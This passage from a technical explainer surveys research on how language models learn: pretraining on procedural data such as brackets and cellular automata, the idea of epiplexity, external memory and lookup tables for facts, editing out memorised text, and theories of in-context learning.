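Hu and colleagues then tested whether the model still used what it had learned from brackets after it was trained on web text. Attention consists of many separate units called heads. After the bracket stage, they identified the half of the heads that mattered most for predicting brackets. They then trained the whole model on web text and disabled the other half. The remaining heads predicted English better than a random half did. This suggests that the model still used what it had learned from brackets, as the exercise view predicts.

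### Grids with a different rule every time

A model can learn the rules of a bracket language once, because they never change. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) used a new rule for every training sequence. A cellular automaton, of which Conway's Game of Life is the best-known example, is a grid of cells that all change at once, each according to the states of its neighbours. The study used a grid of 12 by 12 cells with ten possible states, and each rule was a tiny neural network with random weights. The researchers divided the grid into 36 two-by-two squares and treated each of the 10,000 possible squares as a token. Each training sequence contained about 50 successive grids, and the model had to infer the rule from the early grids to predict the later ones.

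Models with between 400 million and 3 billion parameters trained on 164 million tokens from the automata, then on ordinary text. For the largest, that text was 98 billion tokens of educational web pages. Its perplexity was about 6% lower than that of a model that started from random weights, and it reached that model's final loss with about 38% fewer tokens. In a separate comparison, training first on the automata also prepared a model for web text better than training first on 1.6 billion tokens of web text did.

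Lee and colleagues suggest that a model trained on text first learns shallow patterns, such as which words often occur together, whereas the automata train it from the start to infer a hidden rule. In support of this, they counted the attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to what followed it, which is one mechanism behind in-context learning. Networks trained on the automata had 22 times as many of these heads as networks with random weights.

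The effect on reasoning tests was less impressive. Given 32 attempts per problem, a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained first on automata solved 37.9% of school word problems at least once, compared with 36.6% without that training. On a mixed set of reasoning tasks, the automata training raised the score from 25.9% to 36.5% when the model had four attempts, but lowered it slightly when the model had one.

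Lee and colleagues also found that most of the benefit came from attention, for both code and English. Keeping the MLPs from the automaton stage made the model worse at English, which is the opposite of what Jiang and colleagues found. The two teams used different procedural data, and the MLPs may have learned something useful from Jiang's lists but not from Lee's grids. The best automata for later training on web text produced fairly irregular grids, while the best for code produced more regular ones.

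### How a short program can produce a lot to learn

These results seem to conflict with information theory. A deterministic program can't add information to its input, so a million grids from a simple rule contain little more than the rule and the starting grid. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, argue that this is true only for an observer with unlimited computation. They define how much there is to learn from data X for an observer that has only a limited time T to compute. Among all programs P that can assign probabilities to the data within that time, they choose the program P* that minimises

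|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The first term is the length of the program, and the second is the loss that remains when the program predicts the data, both in bits. A longer program is therefore worthwhile only if it reduces the loss by more bits than it adds in length. The length of the best program, |P*|, is the epiplexity of the data, and the remaining loss is the part that looks random to this observer.

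Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. Their simplest estimate is the area between the loss curve and the final loss. Suppose a model trains on 4 million tokens, its loss averages 5, 3, 2 and 2 bits per token over the four successive millions, and the final loss is 2. The area is 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 4 million bits. If the data is random, the loss never falls, so the area is zero. If the data follows a trivial pattern, the loss might drop from 5 bits to zero within 10,000 tokens, so the area is at most 50,000 bits.

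Finzi and colleagues compared three rules for updating a row of 64 cells, each on or off. Each rule fits in a table with eight entries. The model saw the starting row and had to predict the row 48 steps later. Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's state, so after 48 steps the row is the same except that it has moved 48 places to the right. The model learned this quickly, and the epiplexity was low. Rule 30 produces chaos, and the loss never fell. Under rule 54, the loss kept falling throughout training, so the epiplexity was high.

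The explanation for rule 54 is easier to see in the Game of Life. An observer with enough time can apply the rule over and over, but one with less time does better by learning about the objects that form, such as "gliders" that travel diagonally, how fast they move and what happens when they collide. These objects aren't part of the rule, so describing them takes more space than stating it. In an experiment with rule 54, the researchers also let a model write out intermediate rows. Above a certain amount of computation, it suddenly did better than models that predicted the last row directly, and the epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because the model had found the short rule.

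As with the detective novel, a model can learn a method that the source of its data never used. In another experiment, a program generated a random table of how likely each of eight symbols was to follow each of the others. It printed part of the table, then a sequence generated from the whole table. The model learned to estimate the missing probabilities from the sequence, although the program never estimated anything.

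This theory answers the objection that a model can't learn anything from a simple program, but it doesn't explain why learning about grids should help a model with English. Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures how much structure a model learns, whether or not that structure is useful for a later task.

### Whether the benefit outlasts ordinary training

A head start might fade as training on text continues, or might only affect the average loss. Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026), in *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, tested for both with the stack task. They first tuned the training settings for a model without a procedural stage, then trained models with 135 million and 360 million parameters on about 20 tokens of educational web text per parameter. The stack stage added about 1% more tokens. It did not lower the loss on text, and the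 larger model's loss was slightly higher.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on questions that take several steps, such as where the director of a film was born, and supplied the relevant passages. Scores again measure overlap with the correct answer. For the smaller model, the stack stage raised the average score from 38.1 to 42.0 on one question set, from 41.3 to 43.5 on a second and from 50.4 to 51.2 on a third. The larger model improved on the first two sets but not on the third. The gains came from questions in which each step depends on the answer to the previous one. Questions that compare two separate facts did not consistently improve. The advantage appeared at every point the researchers checked during training on 2.7 billion tokens of text.

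The gain disappeared when the exercise used a queue, where P removes the oldest number instead of the newest, so 4 7 P 2 9 leaves 7 2 9. Models trained first on queues did worse on the questions than models with no procedural stage, although their loss on text was about the same. One possible reason is that a model can solve the queue task by counting the P symbols, skipping that many numbers at the beginning and copying the rest, without working out which P removed which number.

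The stack stage helped most at the very beginning of training, less when the researchers inserted it partway through the text, and not at all when it came after the text. At high learning rates, putting it last damaged the model, and even at the lowest rate, scores ended up slightly below those of a model trained without it.

### Better starting values or a skill

This dependence on timing fits the explanation Krishna and colleagues gave in 2021, that artificial data mainly provides better starting weights. In one version of this explanation, only the size of the weights matters. Networks train badly if their initial weights are too large or too small, and any first stage of training might correct that.

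Several teams have tested whether the size of the trained weights explains the benefit. Lee and colleagues gave a new model random weights with the same basic statistics as those of a 400-million-parameter model trained on automata. Training on automata had lowered the perplexity on web text from 17.83 to 16.32, while the matching random weights lowered it only to 17.77. Shinnick and colleagues shuffled the weights within each part of a stack-trained network, which keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement. On an artificial task of following a chain of up to four links, the shuffled network learned faster than one with ordinary random weights, but much more slowly than the intact one. The size of the weights therefore explains part of the benefit in some cases, but most of it depends on their arrangement.

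Weights that let a network copy a sentence or match brackets give it a skill as well as a starting point for later training. Jiang and colleagues suggest that it may eventually be possible to write such weights directly, without any training. But if the stack stage simply taught a skill that the model could use on any later task, it should also have helped when it came after the text. More likely, the early exercise changes how the model learns from text. That supports the exercise view's claim that pre-training has to build a learner, but not the idea that practice is equally useful at any time.

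The artificial data also replaces only a limited amount of text. In the largest runs on web text, training first on brackets, merged lists or automata reduced the number of tokens needed by about a third in each case, and at least 97% of the remaining tokens were ordinary text. Adding more of the same exercise often gave no further benefit or did harm. Lee and colleagues hope eventually to do most of the training on artificial data and use a small, carefully chosen body of text only to teach meaning, but nobody has yet trained a capable language model that way.

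## Moving facts out of the model into a separate memory

If data without facts can help build a learner, a finished learner might also manage with fewer facts in its parameters. Karpathy's "cognitive core" would keep its problem-solving strategies but look up most facts when it needs them. Karpathy told Patel that such a core might need only about a billion parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, a model of that size could hold roughly a seventh of the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks.

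Karpathy suspects that knowledge gets in the way, mainly because models do badly when a task departs from what is on the internet. Perhaps they rely too much on what they remember. In the same 2025 conversation, Karpathy described writing a small program for training language models, with custom code for combining the work of eight graphics chips. Coding assistants kept trying to replace this code with the standard method. Karpathy also pointed out that a network can recite a random string after training on it once or twice, which no person can do. On this account, poor memory helps people because it forces them to look for general patterns.

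Several teams have tried parts of the proposal. Most gave a model a separate memory for facts, and one removed memorised material from a model after training.

### A table of short phrases

A transformer takes several layers to work out what a familiar name refers to. In one published example, the internal values at the last word of "Diana, Princess of Wales" represented a country in the first three layers, a royal title in the next two, and Diana herself only in the sixth. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* that this wastes layers that could do harder work. Their system, Engram, developed at DeepSeek and Peking University, looks up short phrases in a table instead.

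At each position, Engram looks up the last two tokens and the last three. Suppose that "Princess", "of" and "Wales" are one token each. Engram first removes differences such as capital letters, then puts "of Wales" and "Princess of Wales" through eight hash functions each. Every hash function turns the phrase into a row number in its own table, and each row is a list of numbers adjusted in training like any other parameters. There are too many possible phrases for each to have its own row, so unrelated phrases sometimes share one, but they are unlikely to share all eight. The memory joins the sixteen rows together and supplies the result for this position.

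The same phrase always produces the same rows, whatever the rest of the text is about. The network therefore converts the rows into two further lists, k and v, and compares k with h, its own current values at that position, which already reflect the earlier text:

α = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), where s = h · k / √d.

Here d is the length of the lists, and the network first rescales h and k to a standard size. It then multiplies v by α and, after a small step that mixes in neighbouring positions, adds the result to h. If s is 2, α is 0.88 and the network uses most of the memory, but if s is −3, α is 0.05 and it uses very little. In the examples Cheng and colleagues examined, α was high at the end of names such as "Alexander the Great" and set phrases such as "by the way". A lookup of three tokens can supply the title "Princess of Wales", but the network still has to connect that title with Diana.

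To test Engram fairly, the researchers compared two networks with 26.7 billion parameters each. Both were mixtures of experts, in which each layer's MLP is split into many blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few. The ordinary network selected each token's experts from 72 per layer. The other selected from 55, and the 5.7 billion parameters this freed went to Engram's tables. Both used 3.8 billion parameters per token and trained on the same 262 billion tokens in the same order.

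| Test | Experts only | Experts and Engram |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA (factual questions) | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| MMLU (examination questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 70.1 | 73.8 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 58.4 | 60.6 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8 | 40.8 |

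The reasoning tasks improved most and the two tests of plain recall improved least, which suggests that the table's main effect isn't to let the network store more facts. The two networks have the same number of parameters, so Engram mostly changes where facts are stored. Cheng and colleagues think reasoning improves because the lookup does work that the early layers would otherwise have to do. For names, the internal values at layer 5 of the Engram network most resembled those at about layer 12 of the ordinary one.

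The table can't replace the rest of the network, though. In experiments with smaller networks, the researchers varied the table's share of the parameters that the network leaves unused on any given token. The loss was lowest when that share was 20% to 25%, and it rose again when the share was larger.

Cheng and colleagues also switched off the table in the trained network. The network kept 29% to 44% of its scores on factual tests, but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension, where the passage supplies the answer. So the network can lose access to many facts and still read. They did not draw conclusions about reasoning from this test, because the network had always trained with the table and might do badly on complex tasks without it for that reason alone.

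### How much the contents of the table matter

A network might also benefit from the extra pathway that Engram adds, whatever the table contains. *Does Engram Do Memory Retrieval in Autoregressive Image Generation?* (2026) tested this by filling an image generator's table with fixed random numbers. The images were almost as good as with a learned table, scoring 2.53 against 2.43 on a measure where lower is better. For text, the contents seem to matter more. *Tokenizer-Agnostic Engram Module* (2026) reports that a new language model could use a table trained with a different model, and that the benefit nearly disappeared when the table covered only single tokens.

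Engram does not always help with text either. The two models in *Think Twice* (2026) learned to keep α close to zero, so removing their tables made almost no difference. *Think Twice* attributes this to the tables having only about 1.7 million rows, which made common and rare phrases collide, and to earlier layers having already combined neighbouring tokens.

DeepSeek has nevertheless put Engram into a released model. Its tables hold 196 billion parameters, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), and the rest of the network has 552 billion, according to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*. *NGM* (2026) lists several other models with similar lookups, including Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. One attraction is that the tables can be stored in cheaper memory, because the row numbers depend only on the text and a computer can therefore fetch the rows in advance. In a test by Cheng and colleagues, adding a table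 of 100 billion parameters in this way slowed a model by less than 3%.

### Extra parameters for each document

Engram looks up phrases, but a model can also fetch parameters for a whole subject. In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues at Apple (2025) start with a small "anchor" model that processes every text and add a large bank of parameters. To organise the bank, they used an existing program to convert 3.2 billion web documents into lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar subjects. They sorted the documents into 16 groups, split each group into 16 smaller ones, and repeated the split twice, which gave 65,536 groups at the lowest level.

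In the main experiments, each group in the top three levels had its own block of parameters. A page about a rare metal might belong to a group about science, a smaller one about chemistry and a still smaller one about the elements. The system fetches those three blocks and attaches them to the anchor model's MLPs, and at test time it does the same for a question. The smallest anchor has 160 million parameters, and the system adds 18 million more from a bank of 4.6 billion. Ordinary next-token training adjusts the anchor on every document but each block only on documents from its own group, so a page about football can't overwrite what the chemistry block has learned.

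Fetching blocks makes the model bigger, so the researchers also tested each model with a general-purpose block of the same size. The table gives average scores on seven tests that require specific knowledge and six that rely on common knowledge, some of which include questions about a passage in the prompt.

| Anchor model | Specific knowledge, general block | Specific knowledge, fetched blocks | Common knowledge, general block | Common knowledge, fetched blocks |
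|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters | 35.7 | 40.3 | 47.9 | 48.7 |
| 410 million | 41.8 | 45.9 | 55.5 | 56.1 |
| 1.4 billion | 51.3 | 54.9 | 64.4 | 64.5 |

The fetched blocks helped with specific knowledge, especially rare facts, and made little difference otherwise. For the elements that appear least often in the training text, the 1.4-billion-parameter model gave the right atomic number 17% of the time without the bank and 83% with it. The facts seem to be in the relevant blocks, because blocking the best-matching sixteenth of the bank cut the 410-million-parameter model's accuracy on atomic numbers from 70% to 20%.

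With the general block, the 410-million-parameter model scored 55.5 on common knowledge, compared with 53.2 for an ordinary model trained on the same number of tokens. Pouransari and colleagues suggest that moving rare facts into the bank made room for more widely useful learning. However, the general block adds about 50 million parameters, which may account for some of the difference. The researchers left improvements in the anchor's reasoning to later work.

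The order of training mattered a little. The 160-million-parameter model did better when the anchor trained alone for the first half and then with the bank than when the two trained together from the start. It scored 40.3 instead of 39.6 on specific knowledge, and 48.7 instead of 46.7 on common knowledge. We would expect this if a network has to learn to read competently before it can store facts efficiently.

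### Facts the model never has to predict

A bank of parameters still has to learn its facts through the loss. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) put facts in an ordinary database instead. They used a language model to find specific facts in about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia text and stored 54.6 million of them as entries such as "Napoleon, birth date: August 15, 1769". They then inserted database queries and answers into the training text, so that a sentence about Napoleon's birth would contain the query and its answer just before the date.

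Training uses the usual next-token loss but leaves out the database's answer. It therefore rewards the model for writing a query for Napoleon's birth date at the right moment, but not for recalling the date. When the model then has to predict the date in the sentence, it can copy it from the answer just before. After training, when the model writes a query, a program looks up the closest entry and inserts the answer, and the model continues from there.

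A model with 382 million parameters, trained with a database, scored 31.9% for the accuracy of the biographies it wrote, while the same network trained without one scored 14.0%. Llama 2, which has 7 billion parameters and was trained on a much broader range of text, scored 34.0%. The database helped less with completing short factual statements, where the model's first word was right 34.6% of the time with the database and 34.5% without it.

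On five tests of general language understanding, models with and without the database did about equally well. Leaving specific facts to the database therefore didn't weaken the models' understanding of language, but it also didn't bring the improvement that Karpathy's suspicion might lead one to hope for. The models were small, and Zhao and colleagues say that questions requiring several steps are outside the scope of their method.

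### Model size for facts, data for code

If facts mainly take up space and skills mainly take practice, the best size for a model should depend on what it has to learn. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, measured this with factual questions and computer code, which they used as a stand-in for reasoning. The computation needed to train a model is roughly

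C = 6 × p × t,

where p is the number of parameters and t the number of training tokens. With a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, a developer can train 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, or 200 million parameters on 5 billion. For each of nine budgets, the researchers trained models of different sizes and found the size that gave the lowest loss on the correct answers.

The best model for factual questions was larger and trained on less text than the best model for code. The training data could have caused this difference, since 58% of the documents were rich in facts and only 20% contained code. Roberts and colleagues therefore varied both shares at the smallest budget. Increasing the share of code raised the best model size for code, and increasing the share of factual text did the same for facts. But at equal shares, factual questions still needed more parameters than code. They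 suggest that facts are harder to compress.

The results also suggest that coding depends partly on stored detail. Tests that covered many programming languages required larger models than tests in Python alone, perhaps because the rarer languages are harder to compress at this scale. The study therefore supports the idea that a model without rare facts could be smaller, but it does not test this by removing facts from a model.

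*HRM-Text* (2026) approaches the same idea through the training data. Its model was trained on only 40 billion unique tokens, with a limited share from material chosen for its factual content, and still did well on GSM8K and MATH. However, the training text was formatted as tasks, which gave the model much practice at answering questions, and the model also learned enough facts to get a fair score on MMLU.

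### Cutting memorised material out of a finished model

The closest test of Karpathy's proposal is *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025). The researchers removed parts of OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and checked what still worked. They chose the parts using curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights change.

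If changing the weights in one direction raises the loss by 5 on one memorised passage and by nothing on a million others, the average loss rises by only 0.000005. The average loss is therefore nearly flat in that direction. Changing a mechanism that most texts use raises the loss on all of them, so the average loss curves sharply. The researchers, at the company Goodfire, estimated these average curvatures from about 20 million tokens and removed the flattest directions from the MLPs in three layers, without specifying which facts or passages to remove.

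The edited model recited 3.4% of a set of passages from its training text, compared with 99.9% before the edit. The table gives its scores on other tasks as a percentage of the original model's scores.

| Kind of task | Share of the original score |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |

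The edited model reasoned logically almost as well as before, including on tasks where it had to apply the rules of an invented language given in the prompt. Its recall of rare facts fell most. Accuracy at naming companies' chief executives dropped by 78%, while accuracy on common facts, such as a country's largest city, hardly changed. This supports the idea of a cognitive core, but the edited model still had most of its factual knowledge, so the experiment doesn't show how well a model would reason with very little of that knowledge. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8.

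Mathematics is the exception. In one word problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston four times as many, and Toulouse twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote out the same steps as the original and correctly reached 80 and 160, but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. It could still set up the problem but could no longer do the sum reliably. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the original model had memorised such sums or calculated them with mechanisms it uses for few other texts. If it memorised them, its arithmetic depends on facts. If it calculated them, flat directions hold some skills as well as memories, so removing those directions can't cleanly separate the two.

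Facts may also be hard to remove completely. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) finds that a model often uses different parameters for the same fact in different tasks, and that chain-of-thought reasoning uses further copies of the fact. Removing a fact for one kind of question might therefore leave it available for another. Systems such as the database of Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem by discouraging the model from learning the fact.

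### Knowing what to look up

A model can look up a sum or a date once it has identified that it needs one. It is harder to look up a theorem when the model has no record that the theorem exists, or to detect a conflict between two findings when it has stored neither. An expert who remembers both findings can notice the conflict without searching. Karpathy accepts a version of this objection. A core that had to look up everything could not reason internally, so he would leave it a basic curriculum and remove only the esoteric knowledge.

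*Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) provides some evidence that the difficulty is real. It studies small reasoning models that can call on outside help, which it describes as cognitive cores. They reached a point where more reasoning was useless without a missing piece of information more often than larger models did, and they used the information less effectively when they got it. The small models were also weaker in general, so their lack of stored facts may not be the only cause. The paper's remedy is to train a small model to decide, as it reasons, whether to ask a larger model for help, what to ask, and how large a model to consult.

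## Learning a new task from the prompt

A small model that looks things up gets the results as text in its prompt, so it has to be able to use what it has just read. In-context learning is the general form of this ability. It is the best evidence for the stronger exercise view, because a model trained only on next-token prediction can pick up a task from a few examples while its parameters stay fixed.

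### An outer loop and an inner one

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3 and described its training as two nested loops. The outer loop is pre-training, and the inner loop runs within a single prompt, where the model uses the earlier examples to continue the later ones.

Minimizing the loss encourages an inner loop to form. Suppose a web page lists fifty products with their codes, and each code consists of the product's first three letters followed by its price. The first code is unpredictable. A model that has worked out the rule by the third line can predict the other 47 with almost no loss, while a model that treats each line separately keeps guessing. The web contains a huge number of such lists, each with its own rule, and most of the rules appear nowhere else. Storing every rule would be impractical, but a general method for finding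 the rule in a list lowers the loss on all of them.

Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 solved examples of a task, typically between 10 and 100, and then a new case to complete. It could unscramble words, add three-digit numbers, and use a made-up word after seeing it defined once. They trained eight versions, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and the larger ones generally gained more from the examples.

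However, not every gain of this kind involves learning. On trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with more. Knowing the answer to one trivia question doesn't reveal the answer to the next, so the examples presumably helped by showing what sort of answer to give. Brown and colleagues deliberately defined in-context learning to cover both learning a new task from scratch and recognising a pattern from training.

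*From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) points out that the inner learner may also learn at a different speed from the outer one and start from different assumptions. Pre-training needed about 1,000 exposures to store facts at full capacity in the experiments with invented biographies, whereas GPT-3 could use a new word after one definition in its prompt.

### Fitting a line inside the network

The list of house prices that Amodei described to Patel is an example of linear regression, which means finding the line that best fits a set of points. A simpler prompt might read 1 → 3, 2 → 6, 3 → 9, 4 → ?. The pairs lie on the line y = wx with w = 3, so the model should answer 12.

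A program can find w by gradient descent, the same procedure that trains the network. It starts at w = 0, where every prediction is zero and the errors are 3, 6 and 9. It multiplies each error by its x, sums the results (3 + 12 + 27 = 42) and adds a small fraction of the total to w. If the fraction is a twentieth, w becomes 2.1 and the prediction for x = 4 is 8.4. The errors are now 0.9, 1.8 and 2.7. A second step takes w to 2.73 and the prediction to 10.9, and a third takes the prediction to 11.7.

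A transformer can get the result of the first step without ever calculating w. After that step, the prediction for a new x is

(1/20) × Σᵢ yᵢ × (xᵢ × x), with the sum running over the examples.

This amounts to multiplying the new x by each earlier xᵢ, using the products as weights, and adding up the earlier yᵢ with those weights. For x = 4, the weights are 4, 8 and 12. The weighted sum is 4 × 3 + 8 × 6 + 12 × 9 = 168, and a twentieth of that is 8.4, as before. Attention works in much the same way. It compares the current position with earlier ones and adds up information from them, weighted by how well they match.

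In 2023, Johannes von Oswald and colleagues made this connection exact by constructing weights that make one layer of simplified attention perform one step of gradient descent. When they trained small transformers on regression problems, the networks learned nearly the same solution. Networks with more layers behaved as if they took several steps.

A small network trained only on regression is very different from a language model. Karpathy, who described such work from memory in the October 2025 conversation with Patel, said in-context learning may run a small gradient descent loop in the layers, but that nobody knows. In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) argue for a similar account of GPT models. They report that giving a model examples in the prompt changes its behaviour in several of the same ways as fine-tuning on them, though similar behaviour is weaker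 evidence than matching weights.

Language models can fit lines to data in their prompts, whatever the mechanism. *Meta-in-context learning in large language models* (2023) gave GPT-3 regression problems in its prompt and found that it matched or slightly beat a standard statistical method, Bayesian linear regression with default settings. GPT-3 also got better at learning over a series of such problems. It did better on the last than on the first, apparently because it had adjusted its expectations to the kind of numbers that kept coming up.

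A language model also stores far more data about each token in its prompt than about each token in its training data. Patel calculates that the larger Llama 3 keeps about 320 kilobytes of internal values for each prompt token, some 35 million times the 0.07 bits per training token that its parameters can hold. This ratio overstates the difference in information, because a token from a list of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits. The rest of the stored data comes from the network's processing of that token, and later positions can use it directly.

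### Which data produces the ability

Next-token prediction does not always lead to in-context learning. Stephanie Chan and colleagues showed this in 2022 by training transformers on sequences of handwritten characters, each followed by its label. Each character had the same label in every sequence, so a network could store the pairs in its parameters. But in some sequences the final character had already appeared several times with its label, so the network could copy the label from earlier in the sequence instead. The researchers then tested the networks on unfamiliar characters, whose labels were available only in the prompt.

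Networks learned to use the prompt when the training data came in bursts, with the same few characters repeated within a sequence, and when there were very many characters, most of them rare. When trained on evenly mixed data with few characters, they memorized the labels instead. Natural text is also bursty. An unusual surname may appear thirty times in one article and in no other. When a few characters were common and the rest increasingly rare, roughly as words are in a language, a network could learn both to use the prompt and to memorize labels.

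Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers*, drew on biology to predict which strategy a network would use. They compared a network's parameters to genes and its prompt to cues from the environment. Water fleas with the same genes, for example, grow a protective helmet and a tail spine if they detect chemicals from predators, and save the energy if they don't. Biologists expect such flexibility where conditions change often and reliable cues signal the change. Where conditions stay the same for many generations, evolution tends to build the trait into the genes.

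The researchers, at Google DeepMind and Princeton, trained small four-layer transformers on two tasks. In the first, the prompt gave ten points on a wave, y = A sin(x + φ), and the network had to predict the height at another point. After each training step, A and φ changed according to

new value = α × old value + (1 − α) × random draw.

With α = 0 the wave at every step was unrelated to the others, and with α = 1 the wave never changed. Random noise in the ten points made the prompt less reliable. The second task used 1,623 handwritten characters, each with a hidden label of 0 or 1 that could flip between training steps. The prompt showed two labelled characters, including the character in question, whose label was sometimes wrong.

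To find out which source a network relied on, the researchers gave it prompts that contradicted the current training task and calculated

S = E_training / (E_prompt + E_training),

where E_prompt is the network's error measured against the answer the prompt implied, and E_training its error against the answer that was correct in training. If the errors are 0.1 and 0.9, S is 0.9 and the network is mostly following the prompt.

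The results largely matched the prediction. Networks relied on the prompt when the task kept changing and the prompt was reliable, and on their parameters when the task was stable. For the waves, though, the formula that makes the task more stable also makes it less varied. Repeated averaging pulls A and φ towards the middle of their range, and at α = 0.8 their variance settles at a ninth of what fresh draws would give. Networks may therefore have stored the wave partly because the waves had become more alike. The labels don't have this problem, and networks stored those too when they were stable, except when the prompt was always right. Then they kept copying from the prompt even if the labels never changed.

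Ku and colleagues explain the exception by how hard each strategy is to learn. Storing 1,623 labels takes many examples, while copying a label only requires matching two pictures. They measured difficulty by adding up a network's loss over all of training, in conditions that strongly favoured one strategy. Copying was easier to learn for the characters, and storing was easier for the waves, where following the prompt requires a regression method. Networks tended to adopt the easier strategy first. With perfectly stable labels, they began by using the prompt and gradually moved to using labels stored in their parameters, and with moderately stable waves they did the reverse. When the researchers cut the number of characters to 100, which made storing easier, networks started with stored labels and only later switched to the prompt.

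These are tiny networks on artificial tasks, but the principle suggests how ordinary text could teach a model both facts and in-context learning. A model can store the capital of France because it is the same in every document, whereas the meaning of x in a proof, or of "the defendant" in a judgment, changes between documents and is explained in each one. If so, the same loss produces both kinds of learning, depending on how often the information changes.

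### Recognising a task or learning it

Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed a more modest account in 2021. Each document has some hidden theme or format that makes it hang together, and a model that predicts documents well has to infer it. Given a prompt of examples, the model infers what they have in common in the same way, then continues accordingly. In symbols,

p(next | prompt) = Σ p(next | prompt, task) × p(task | prompt), with the sum running over the tasks the model knows.

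Suppose a model knows three rules for numbers and initially gives doubling a probability of 0.5, adding two 0.3, and squaring 0.2. The example 2 → 4 fits all three, so for 3 it predicts 6, 5 and 9 with those same probabilities. A second example, 3 → 9, leaves only squaring, and the model answers 25 for 5 with certainty. The model already knew how to square, and the two examples only identified squaring as the rule to use. If the second example had been 3 → 7, none of its rules would fit. Xie and colleagues trained transformers on artificial documents with hidden themes that play the same role as these rules. The transformers learned in context, but failed when the prompt followed a theme absent from training.

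Recognition explains GPT-3's improvement on trivia well, and a 2022 experiment suggests that it explains much more. Sewon Min and colleagues gave the examples in a prompt random labels, so a positive film review might be marked "negative". Twelve models, including GPT-3, did almost as well on many classification tasks as they did with the right labels. They can't have learned the task from those random labels. The examples probably indicated what kind of text and answer the task involved, and the models could already judge a review.

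The following year, researchers at Google swapped the labels consistently, so that every favourable review was labelled "negative". A model that only recognises the task should keep giving the usual labels, and small models mostly did. The largest ones tended to follow the swapped labels, even though this contradicted what they had learned about the two words. They could also learn from labels with no relevant meaning, such as "foo" and "bar". Both sets of results can be right. Random labels contain no rule to learn, so models fall back on recognising the task, but large models can learn a new rule when the examples are consistent.

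In 2023, Allan Raventós and colleagues found a similar change by varying the training data instead of the model. They trained transformers on linear regression problems that used a limited number of different lines. If a network has seen only slopes 2 and 5 and can only recognise familiar lines, it should choose slope 2 when given points on a line with slope 3, and answer 8 for x = 4 instead of 12. Networks trained on few lines behaved this way. Those trained on more than a certain number of lines learned new ones from the prompt, fitting them about as well as a standard regression method.

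In an extreme version of this idea, every training sequence follows a new rule. In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) trained a transformer with 300 million parameters on 150 billion tokens of artificial data containing no human language. Each sequence came from a different small random program with 8 to 32 interacting variables. Unlike the models trained first on cellular automata, described earlier, this one was not then trained on ordinary text. The researchers froze its parameters and gave it text from Wikipedia.

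The model reads single bytes, of which there are 256, so its loss would be 8 bits per byte if it gave every byte equal probability. After a million bytes of context, or about 200,000 English words, its loss had fallen to between 0.9 and 2.4 bits per byte in English, Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, Japanese and Korean. When given lists of numerals instead, the model learned to count. After 8,192 examples, it picked the larger of two three-digit numbers 97% of the time when one was half the other, and 68% of the time when they differed by a fifteenth.

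The model can't have recognised Korean. Yet Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich describe what it does with essentially the formula above, replacing the tasks with random programs and weighting each program by how well it explains the text so far. The dispute over whether models recognise tasks or learn them is therefore partly about how broad a family of tasks training has prepared a model for. *From Frege to chatGPT* similarly notes that a problem can be new to the inner learner but of a type familiar to the outer one.

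But predicting bytes is a much lower standard than understanding a language. PPMd, a compression program that learns statistics from a file as it goes, needed 1.82 bits per byte for computer code, compared with the model's 1.54. The researchers also chose the settings of their random programs by how well the model later predicted human language, so the training data was not entirely independent of the test.

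### A language from a grammar book

Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues used it to test what a model can learn from a prompt. The materials were a linguist's grammar book, a word list and a few hundred sentences with translations. Claude 2, the best model they tried, scored 44.7 translating into English and 45.8 translating into Kalamang, on a measure of how many short runs of letters a translation shares with a reference translation. A person who had studied the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5, which could take the whole grammar book in its prompt, translated into Kalamang about as well as that person.

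The model seemed to be reading a textbook and applying it, which was encouraging for anyone who hopes long prompts could replace learning on the job. Later in 2024, Seth Aycock and colleagues tested that interpretation by separating the book's grammar explanations from its example sentences. Almost all the improvement in translation came from the example sentences. An ordinary translation model fine-tuned on the same sentences did about as well as a language model with the book.

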